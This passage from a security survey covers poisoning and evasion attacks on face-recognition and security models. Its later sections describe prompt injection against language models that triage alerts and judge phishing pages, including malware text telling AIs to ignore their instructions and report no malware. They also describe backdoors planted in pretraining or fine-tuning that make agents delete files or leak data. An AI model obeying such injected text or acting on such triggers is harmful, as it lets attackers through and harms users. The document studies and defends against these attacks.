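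Qualified trust service providers, which provide legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services under EU law, have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules that cover face matching, presentation attacks and injection attacks (Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*).

### Fakes in the training data

A fake that passes the check could do further damage if the service later trains models on its own records. Because the service accepted the applicant, it may label the images genuine. A liveness model or deepfake detector trained on them would learn to treat the traces left by the forger's software as genuine.

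No public case shows this happening, and there appear to be no published measurements of the effect. Group-IB doesn't mention whether the Indonesian institution retrained any model on the 1,100 accounts, which made up about 0.055% of its users. Spelter and colleagues' backdoor always worked with a smaller share of altered data, 0.005% of network flows, but the researchers had deliberately given those flows a consistent trigger. Fraudsters who use the same software might accidentally leave a similarly consistent mark, or their pictures might differ too much for a model to learn anything from them.

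A lender can get some protection by waiting several months before training, because loans to fake borrowers will go unpaid and the lender can then correct many of the labels. Waiting works less well for accounts that criminals open to move money, since these may look normal for a long time. Deleting selfies soon after the check protects customers' privacy, but a service that has already trained on them can't later find the fakes.

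Training only on confirmed fakes creates a different problem, because the service could already catch those fakes. Group-IB complains that good deepfake data are scarce, which makes the caught fakes valuable, but a detector trained on them may improve least against the fakes that got through. An accepted fake can change the system more directly where face recognition updates a stored template after each login, because no engineer has to retrain the model first.

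## Face recognition that updates itself at each login

A phone that unlocks by face compares the face in front of it with a stored record of its owner's face, called a template. Some devices add to the template after each successful login. On these devices, an impostor who gets in once can alter the template, so the same login is both an identity attack and data poisoning.

### What a template is and why it changes

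When the owner enrols, a neural network turns each picture of the face into a row of numbers, as in the face match of a remote identity check. The device stores these rows or their average, c. At login it computes a new row, x, and accepts it if the two are close enough:

$$\lVert x-c\rVert\le d$$

The vendor sets the threshold d. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a set of certification rules, requires vendors to show that their products accept at most one stranger in 10,000. The strangers in that test don't try to resemble the owner, and according to the rules, the figure does not measure how well a product resists a deliberate attack.

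Faces also change. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) found that similarity scores declined gradually as time passed since a person's first picture. A looser threshold would make it easier for the owner to log in, but also for strangers, so designers often use a self-updating template instead. When a new picture matches the template closely enough, the system adds it to the template. Updating could require a closer match than logging in, but *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports that most current systems use the same threshold for both.

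### Moving the template one login at a time

Suppose each picture is a point on a line. The owner's template, the average of ten enrolment pictures, is at 0, and the attacker's face is at 1.4. The device accepts and learns from any picture within 1.0 of the template, so it rejects the attacker. But if the attacker wears a disguise that puts a picture at 1.0, the device accepts it and the average moves to 0.09. The device will now accept a picture at 1.09, so the attacker needs slightly less disguise next time.

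| Disguised logins | Template | Distance to attacker's bare face | Device accepts the bare face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.40 | no |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.31 | no |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.15 | no |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.01 | no |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.95 | yes |

After six logins, the attacker can get in without the disguise. The owner's usual picture is only 0.45 from the template, so the owner still gets in too.

The idea goes back to 2012, when Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, applied earlier results on anomaly detectors to faces. They worked out the minimum number of poisoned pictures, m, needed to drag a template the whole distance D to the attacker's face. It depends on whether the device averages in every picture it has ever accepted or keeps the weight of each new picture fixed at 1/n:

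$$m\ge n\left(e^{D/d}-1\right)\ \text{(all pictures kept)}\qquad m\ge \frac{nD}{d}\ \text{(fixed weight)}$$

In the example, the attack therefore takes at least 31 pictures if the device keeps everything, and at least 14 with a fixed weight. Making the template adapt quickly to changes such as a new beard also makes it easier to shift toward another person's face.

Biggio and colleagues tested this with 40 volunteers, a simple face matcher and an attacker who knew everything about the system. With fixed weights, the attacker's chance of being accepted rose from about 1% to 10–20% after five poisoned pictures, and approached 50% for most victims after ten. By then the system was also rejecting many victims. The group's *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per user and to attackers who know less.

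### Biometric Backdoors

Lovisotto and colleagues updated the attack for deep neural networks and assumed a more limited attacker, who can hold the phone and has one photo of the owner but cannot see the template or feed in digital images. An attacker who could inject video would not need to poison anything. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the network, the comparison method and the threshold.

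The disguise is a pair of glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame, computed to shift the network's output for the attacker's face part of the way towards the owner's. Each step needs a new pair. The attacker doesn't know the device's exact threshold for accepting a face, but can estimate it by practising on other people's faces, because these networks tend to place different people at similar distances from one another. The systems accepted roughly 80% of the disguised pictures made using this estimate.

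The researchers ran the whole experiment on a computer, drawing the glasses onto photographs. They enrolled each victim with ten pictures and tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The ranges in the table cover three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the attempts include those the system rejected.

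| What the system compares a login with | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A learned boundary around the stored pictures | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Comparing with the closest stored picture is the weakest method because a single poisoned picture can be enough to let the attacker in. On the line above, the first disguised picture sits at 1.0, which is 0.4 from the attacker's face. Averaging dilutes that picture among the ten genuine ones, but giving recent pictures more weight removes much of this benefit. With FaceNet and averaging, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate after three attempts from 9% to 55%.

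The owner would notice little, since the systems rejected hardly any more of the owner's pictures as the attack went on. In the earlier work by Biggio's group, the system rejected more than 40% of the owner's pictures after five poisoned ones, partly because it discarded old pictures. An owner who keeps getting rejected will probably enrol again, which removes the poison.

An attacker who designed the glasses on a different network did much worse, succeeding in 5 to 30% of pairings after ten attempts. The target system usually accepted none of the glasses. This attacker could still calibrate the threshold estimate on the target system, so an outsider without that access might do even worse.

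The attack would probably also achieve less in practice because a real owner unlocks the phone many times a day and pulls the average back, much as normal days pull back a behaviour baseline. In both groups' simulations, every update during the attack came from the attacker. If the attacker supplies a share p of the updates in the example and the owner's pictures stay at 0, the template settles at p/(1 − p). To reach 0.4, the attacker has to supply more than two of every seven updates, which is a lot for somebody who borrows the phone now and then. Genuine logins don't protect a system in this way if it compares each new picture with the closest stored one, because a poisoned picture works for as long as it stays in the template.

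### Looking at the direction of updates

An earlier defence from Biggio's group cancels a run of updates if they move the template too far too quickly. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a new moustache can cause the same shift. Their own detector uses the direction of the updates instead of the distance. Poisoned pictures all lie on the attacker's side of the owner's average, while genuine ones should scatter around it. For two successive updates, the detector takes the step from the average to each picture and compares the two steps with the similarity formula that remote identity checks use for faces. A value near 1 means that both pictures lie in the same direction. If the value exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious pictures and returns to the earlier template.

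The researchers compared poisoned sequences with 1.13 million genuine updates, grouped so that the owner had a beard, wore glasses, faced the same way or was about the same age throughout. These genuine updates are hard to distinguish from poisoned ones because such pictures also tend to lie in one direction. The equal error rate, at which the detector misses poisoned updates at the same rate as it flags genuine ones, was 5 to 8% overall and 11 to 15% for glasses, perhaps because sunglasses are rare in the training data and strongly affect the networks' output.

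If a phone updated its template daily, an error rate of 8% would mean about 29 false alarms a year. That is tolerable because the owner can still log in when a false alarm blocks an update, and the rate should be lower on ordinary days.

With averaging, the detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned picture, when the system still accepted under 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. This detection rate is better than would be expected from the equal error rate, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. For a system that uses the closest stored picture, detection at the second poisoned picture is often too late, because 38 to 61% of attacks in the table had already succeeded after one. The detector also compares each update only with the previous one, so a genuine login between two poisoned pictures would keep it from comparing them. The published test did not include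 this case.

### What phones and laptops do

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID, the face unlock on iPhones, updates itself. After a successful match, Face ID may use the new measurements for a limited number of further matches and then discard them. After a near miss, it adds the new face data if the user immediately enters the passcode. It drops this added data after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it. According to Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology*, the fingerprint reader also refines its record over time. Apple also says that the Vision Pro headset's iris scanner updates its template after each successful login.

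Windows Hello lets the user decide whether to update the face template. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* advises users who aren't recognised to sign in with a PIN or password and then improve recognition themselves. A user guide, *Improve facial recognition sign in for account in Windows 11*, shows that Windows asks for the PIN again before it records new pictures. An impostor with a good disguise but no PIN can't change the template this way.

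Lovisotto and colleagues present their simulated system as similar to Face ID, but it kept every accepted picture permanently, whereas Face ID's additions expire. Face ID also uses infrared and depth images and has a separate network for detecting masks and photos, so a colour pattern designed for ordinary photographs might have little effect. The success rates above are therefore weak evidence about iPhones. Apple's limit of five failed matches before the phone demands a passcode would stop most attackers who designed their disguises against the wrong network, but it would rarely stop one whose disguises work 80% of the time.

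The passcode route could, in principle, let a sibling who looks similar and knows the passcode add their face data to the template without any special glasses. Anyone who knows the passcode can already open the phone, but the added face data might keep working for a while after the owner changes the passcode.

Lovisotto and colleagues report no case of template poisoning outside the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that the attack is rare, because it is designed so that the owner notices nothing. Apple also says that Face ID data never leaves the device, so no company could find a pattern by comparing many phones. A better reason to think the attack is rare is that an attacker with repeated access to someone's phone can usually watch them type the passcode.

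### Backdoors in the shared models

Template poisoning affects one person's record, but a backdoor in the network that measures faces would affect every user, because they all share that network. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested such backdoors on complete face recognition systems, where one model finds the face, another checks that it is live and a third turns it into numbers for matching.

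In the main attack, an insider enrols while wearing a trigger, such as a patterned patch. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the insider. Poisoning the training data was enough to plant this backdoor, without any control over the training itself. Without an insider, a backdoor meant to match ordinary users succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

A trigger has to get past all three models, so its overall success rate is the product of three rates. The table gives examples from one of the 20 systems tested. Only the model named in the first column had a backdoor.

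| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Face found | Judged live | Matched to the insider | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face finder | wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness model | wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Matching network | wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Matching network | small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

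The backdoored face detector outputs rotated positions for the eyes and mouth, so the software straightens the face incorrectly. The other models were not trained on such distorted faces and appear to treat them all as similar.

The wave pattern makes the backdoors look stronger than they are. The matching network in the second row is clean, yet it matched 89.6% of pairs of different people who had the pattern. A backdoor in that network raised the figure only to 95.3%. The small patch fooled a clean matching network about 3% of the time and a backdoored one 97.8% of the time, so the backdoor caused nearly all of those false matches. However, an ordinary liveness model stopped most of the attempts that used the patch.

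Le Roux and colleagues also trained a matching network to respond to a beige sticky note and tested it on ten people in front of a webcam. The note worked about 70% of the time when both pictures were taken on the same day, but only about 20% of the time across different days, when conditions such as the lighting had changed. It stopped working when a hand covered two of its sides.

The matching network learned the patch backdoor reliably at a poisoning rate of 0.05% but failed to learn it at 0.01%. It trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so at the lower rate only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned picture, and the network apparently forgot the trigger in between. The researchers therefore recommend datasets with many people and a cap on the number of pictures of each. They also found that networks learn a poisoned identity unusually fast. Removing the ten identities learned fastest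 early in training eliminated the backdoor in all five network designs they tried. This also removed some innocent people's pictures, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Poisoning a liveness model without false labels takes far more data. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, hid features of one chosen fake in pictures of live faces, which kept their correct label. The trained models then accepted that fake up to 100% of the time, but only after the researchers had replaced 50 to 60% of the live training pictures. They write that overall accuracy barely changed, which was true of one model, but the other's average error rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. An attacker who controls half of a company's live pictures could probably get in more easily by other means.

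Supplying a finished model is a more plausible attack. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) assume that a company downloads a pre-trained face network and builds its own classifier on top. Their triggers are natural-looking changes such as a different eyebrow shape or makeup. Many defences add noise to a picture and flag it if the network's output stays unusually stable, so Chen and colleagues trained the network to become unstable whenever the trigger is present. A check for unusual instability, like the one Yudin and colleagues proposed for network traffic, might work better. The experiments covered classifiers for race, emotion and age, so it is unclear how well the method would work for matching identities.

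A company that suspects a downloaded model has a backdoor can search for the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that looks for wearable objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, that change a network's output. The true trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute-force search.

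## Language models that read security alerts

Alarms from malware classifiers, intrusion detectors and sign-in risk engines usually go to a team that decides which are real. Most are false, and reading them takes time, so more and more teams give part of the work to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design in which software puts a batch of log entries or alerts into the model's input and asks it to label each one, summarise the incident or recommend a response. Google already uses a language model to review spam that Gmail users report. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) reports that malware analysts connect models to their tools for taking programs apart, and that some let the model run commands on a computer.

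### Text that the attacker wrote

When someone probes a website for weaknesses, the server records text they chose, including the address they requested, the browser name they sent and any username they tried. Attackers also write phishing emails and the readable text inside malicious programs. Anyone who can reach a public server can therefore get a sentence into the model's input without having an account or breaking in.

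A conventional malware classifier would turn such a sentence into a slight change in a few numbers, but a language model receives it as text, in the same input as its own instructions, and may follow it. This attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, is a form of evasion. An attacker can also poison the text a model learns from or the reference material it looks up while working.

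### What 250 documents can do

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that developers collect mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to get poisoned pages into that text. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens.

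Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also halved and doubled the clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

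The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given the text before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

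This backdoor made the model write gibberish when the trigger was present and left its output normal otherwise. It didn't make the model leak data or call an attack harmless. If a security team used such a model, an attacker could spoil the summary of one chosen alert, but an analyst would notice. The researchers also planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

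Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker seem to need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands. When the trigger was a word that occurs naturally in folder names, their largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts. However, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries worked, so an 8% chance on each try would be enough to produce that figure. An alert sorter normally reads each alert once, so the single-try rate would matter more there. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a trigger that the attacker had to insert, the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 tries. However, success rose steeply with model size, and 4 billion parameters is small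 by current standards.

### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

Developers often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. A security company might use its analysts' past decisions on alerts. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes how outside attackers can poison such data, for example by planting instructions in web pages that an agent visits while its developers record its actions for training. Attackers can poison data made from past alerts too, since alerts contain text that attackers wrote.

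Microsoft's November 2026 findings on poisoned fine-tuning concern coding agents, which write and run software, rather than security tools. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, a paper from the same month by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Northeastern University, reports detailed measurements. The team, three of whom also co-wrote *Trained to betray*, fine-tuned two small open models on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned versions of some of them. The poisoning was meant to make an agent delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to the attacker when it read material containing the trigger.

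| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Share of the final training mix | Success on unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | up to 8% | 0% |
| 25% | 17% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 25% | 84–95% |

The first row covers only one of the three harmful actions. The final shares are lower because each poisoned example came with an extra clean version, which taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was missing.

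Poisoning ten per cent of the examples, or roughly 240, had no effect on unfamiliar code, though about the same number of documents was enough to produce gibberish in the other experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but 250 poisoned examples are clearly not enough for every attack.

An outsider who slips text into a vendor's alerts could hardly supply a quarter of the training mix. Syros and colleagues instead assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it for others to download. Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, which might warn a careful user. A short round of further training then raised the smaller model's score on one coding test from 24.1% to 35.6%, above its original 31.0%, and left the backdoor intact. The larger model recovered less well, and its score on a harder test stayed at 47.4%, down from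 54.3% before the backdoor was planted.

The poisoned examples also taught the models to mention the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed those mentions from the examples, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar code fell to 1% or less. A team that saves and searches its agents' reasoning might therefore catch this kind of attack.

Another option is to scan a downloaded model for backdoors before using it, the approach described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small enough that a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

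### False threat reports

A model's training data soon go out of date, so many systems use a search program to find passages that resemble the alert and add them to the model's input. For security work, the obvious source is threat reports, in which companies and researchers describe attacks and list the internet addresses and files involved.

An attacker could publish a false report stating that a certain server belongs to a harmless research project, which would give the model a source for the wrong conclusion. Attackers know roughly what alerts their activity will raise, so they can word the report to match those alerts. A false report could also list a competitor's server as malicious, much like the doctored files of 2013 that led Microsoft's antivirus software to block genuine printer programs.

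This kind of poisoning works without retraining. Deleting the report should end it, unless the system has stored a conclusion drawn from the report. Microsoft warns that instructions or false "facts" planted in an AI assistant's memory can influence its later answers. An alert sorter that had recorded a server as harmless could keep clearing its traffic after the report was deleted.

A team can restrict searches to publishers it trusts and require two independent sources before a report can be used to clear an alert. Independence is hard to establish, as it is with antivirus votes, because ten websites may all have copied one report.

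### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A malicious program uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025 contained text instructing AI systems to forget their earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The program looked half finished, and nobody knows why its author included the text.

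Pandey and Bhujang's experiment suggests that better wording might have worked. They generated artificial log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless for each test, and added one of four kinds of text to the malicious ones. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, then analysed the entries. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions and text that imitated computer encoding never got an attack labelled harmless, but text written as if by a security administrator did so 68% of the time. Fake formatting, which made the log appear to end with an official verdict, worked best on summaries.

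The table gives the success rate of whichever text worked best in each case.

| Defence | Attack labelled harmless | Misleading summary | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that fixed answers were the strongest defence, cutting the attack's average success across all four kinds of text from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes two kinds that rarely or never worked, and an attacker would not choose among the four at random. Against the most effective text, the phrase filter did at least as well as fixed answers, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together.

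Summaries are hard to protect because they can mislead without containing a false label. In the undefended test, fake formatting mostly led the model to omit or play down the attack, so a monitor that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every case.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier studies. It predicted that plain commands would succeed 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero.

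Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested models that judge phishing websites, a task similar to judging phishing emails. They created 2,000 test pages by hiding each of 25 messages in each of eight places on imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. The models received each page's code, screenshot and address. Without hidden text, the models recognised every imitation page as phishing. The researchers then repeated the test on 25 real phishing sites, with nine hidden messages each, and checked 250 ordinary websites for false alarms.

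| Model | Imitation pages, simple prompt | With defence | Real phishing sites, simple prompt | With defence | False alarms, simple prompt | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

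In the first four columns of figures, wrong verdicts, refusals and unreadable answers all count as successes for the attacker. The most effective messages claimed the page was part of a training course or a research project.

### Separating evidence from instructions

The defence in the phishing experiment has three parts. First, it encloses the page between markers with unpredictable names, so an attacker can't fake the end of the page, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside. Second, it looks up the real web addresses of the brand the page appears to represent. Third, a program checks that the model's answer has the required form.

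How well this defence works depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 almost always kept to its task on the imitation pages, while Llama 4 Maverick still failed on more than half of them. A longer, more detailed prompt is no substitute for the defence, because on its own it lowered GPT-5's failure rate to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's to 76.2%.

Refusals and broken answers are simpler to handle, because the system can treat them as alarms. The hidden text can also be evidence of an attack, since honest login pages have little reason to address an AI system. A filter that finds such text should probably raise an alert as well as delete it, though web pages that discuss prompt injection would cause some false alarms.

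### What the model may decide alone

Since no model reliably separates instructions from data, much of the risk depends on what a wrong answer can trigger. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model only advise on serious alerts, and that it never recommend inaction without evidence that a program can check. Hu and colleagues suggest running agents in isolation with few permissions and having a person approve risky commands. These limits help whether the bad instruction came from the training data, a false report or a log entry.

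Human checks also take time, and if an analyst rereads every alert that the model dismisses, the model saves no work. A team could let the model dismiss minor alerts and recheck a random 5% of them. The recheck would have a 5% chance of catching any one wrongly dismissed alert, and a 64% chance of catching at least one if an intrusion caused 20 of them.

Conventional detectors don't follow instructions, so they can serve as a further check. Suppose injected text gets an attack past the language model 33% of the time, and a conventional detector misses 7% of attacks. If either tool can raise the alarm and their errors are independent, only about 2% of attacks get past both, but the system also produces both tools' false alarms.

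In alert sorting, though, the conventional detector has usually raised the alarm, and the language model then confirms or dismisses it. The team can block the model from dismissing high-scoring alerts, or require each dismissal to be supported by a source that the attacker didn't write. The brand lookup in the phishing defence is one such source, and an ordinary program could compare the addresses without a language model. However, the lookup needs a complete and current list of brands' addresses, and the system identifies the brand from fields that the attacker also writes, such as the page's title.

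## Methods for finding poisoned training data

Sanitisation means searching training data for poisoned samples and removing them before a model learns from them. The usual measure of success is poison recall, the share of poisoned samples that the search removes. Reject On Negative Impact tests how much damage each email does, and Deep k-NN compares each app's label with its neighbours' labels. In a backdoor attack, defenders can also look for the trigger that the poisoned samples usually share.

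### Rare values

Isolation Forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, looks for outliers. It builds many trees, each from a small random sample of the data. At every branch it picks a random feature and splits the samples at a random value, and it carries on until each sample is alone. A file with an odd value usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a file that resembles many others takes longer. The score is

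$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where h̄(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate sample x, and c(n) is the typical number for trees built from n samples. With 256 samples per tree, c is about 10.2. A file that is alone after four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes the typical number scores 0.5. The defender removes the highest-scoring share of the data, and has to choose that share without knowing how much poison there is.

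The method needs neither labels nor trusted data, but it works only if the poisoned samples look unusual. It also flags unusual samples that are not poisoned, such as a program built with uncommon tools.

### Shared directions in feature space

Poisoned samples can share a feature even if none stands out alone. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for this feature inside a neural network trained on the suspect data. The network's later layers turn each sample x into a row of numbers, its representation R(x). The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so training tends to amplify its signal in R(x). In the paper's image experiments, this signal was too weak to find in the raw pixels.

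For each class, the defender subtracts the average representation R̂ and finds v, the direction in which the samples vary most. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples and trains a new network. If ε is the largest fraction of poisoned samples the defender expects, the procedure removes a fraction 1.5ε of the samples in every class, including classes with no poisoned samples.

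The direction v points towards the poison only if there is enough of it. Suppose clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts poisoned samples by a distance Δ in one of them. The variance in that direction becomes

$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

With 5% poison and a shift of 10, the variance is 5.75, which is easy to spot. With 0.1% poison, it is only 1.1. A natural difference, such as the one between games and office programs, could easily have a larger variance and become v instead.

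Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned samples are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. That means 11 standard deviations for 5% poison and 24 for 1%. The constant is rough, and the method can succeed with a smaller gap, but it can find a small amount of poison only if the trigger is strong.

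They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Poisoning 250 pictures, or 5% of one class, made a network misclassify about 90% of test pictures that carried the trigger. After filtering and retraining, that rate was often within one percentage point of a clean network's. However, the poisoned pictures had false labels, and a plane labelled as a bird differs from real birds in many ways besides the trigger. Clean-label poison consists of genuine members of the class.

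*SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version that omits the squaring and flags only samples far above the average. This avoids flagging clean outliers far below the average, but v and −v are equally valid directions, so the defender must first determine which side of the average the poisoned samples are on.

### Clusters

Poisoned samples may also form a group of their own. HDBSCAN, a common clustering algorithm, finds dense groups of samples separated by sparser regions, and can leave scattered samples outside every cluster. The defender treats small, tight clusters as suspicious. If the minimum cluster size is 0.5% of the data, an attacker who poisons only 0.1% can't produce a cluster made up entirely of poisoned samples.

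A simpler method, Activation Clustering, uses the network's representations to split each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tried it on four clean-label image backdoors. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4% but left the others at 89% or more.

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024) adapt clustering to security data. They cluster on a carefully chosen subset of the features, then isolate suspicious clusters step by step. Leaving features out probably helps a great deal, because a trigger of 8 or 16 values barely changes the distance between two files when each is described by more than 2,000 values.

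### The same filter, different triggers

In an October 2026 experiment, Utomo and colleagues showed how much the attacker's choices affect how well a filter works. They kept the features of a malware trigger fixed and changed only how they chose the values. The poisoning rate was 1%, and Isolation Forest removed 2% of the samples it examined. In the first four columns of figures below, the carriers (the harmless files that received the trigger) already resembled malware. The success rates are for models trained without the filter.

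| Trigger values | Success, EMBER 2018 | Poison removed | Success, EMBER2024 | Poison removed | Success, EMBER2024, random carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 16% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% | 10% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% | 7% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% | 11% |
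| Values from typical harmless files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 3% |

On the 2018 data, Isolation Forest removed every poisoned sample from an attack with a 98% success rate but none from an attack with an 87% success rate. An attacker who expects the filter can therefore avoid it completely by accepting a success rate about 11 percentage points lower. Choosing high values instead lowers the success rate by only four points, and 94% of the poisoned samples still get past the filter.

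The other two filters showed the same pattern less sharply. HDBSCAN removed 64 to 77% of the poison for the two most conspicuous triggers, and 27 to 44% for two that blended in but still worked well. Spectral signatures removed 59 to 98% and 1 to 10%, respectively. The spectral filter may have been at a disadvantage because it worked on selected file features rather than a neural network's representations. HDBSCAN looks like the best of the three against triggers that blend in, although Utomo and colleagues don't report how many clean files each filter removed.

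The attacks on EMBER2024 depend on malware-like carriers, since every trigger succeeded only 3 to 17% of the time with random ones. Each figure averages only three runs, and some varied widely between runs (the 79% has a standard deviation of 19 points). Utomo and colleagues changed numbers in a table and did not build any programs. They limited themselves to features that an attacker can plausibly edit, but nobody has shown that working malware could carry the triggers that escaped detection.

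### Disagreement between models

Nested training, described in *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022), relies on models instead of distances. Several classifiers are trained on different subsets of the data, and their disagreement is used to decide which samples to remove. Suppose an attacker gets one piece of malware labelled harmless, and it lands in one of ten separate subsets. The nine models trained without it will mostly classify it as malicious, which exposes the false label. In tests on network traffic, the same research group found that ten simple classifiers together could withstand poisoning of 30% of the training data.

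A widespread trigger is harder to expose this way. If an attacker plants 6,000 triggered files and the defender splits the data into ten parts, each model trains on about 600 of them. All ten models may learn the backdoor and agree with one another.

The method in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) relies on poisoned samples being more sensitive to noise than clean ones. Yudin and colleagues rely on the same difference for detectors already in service. On the EMBER data, Ho, Reddy and colleagues' version of nested training raised detection of triggered malware from 3.4% to 93.2%.

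They also noticed that triggered malware often got past an unpoisoned classifier, which in one case detected only 3.6% of it. Some of a backdoor's apparent success can therefore be ordinary evasion, which removing poison from the training data won't necessarily stop. Utomo and colleagues avoid this confusion by counting only triggered malware that an unpoisoned model still detects.

### Comparison with verified samples

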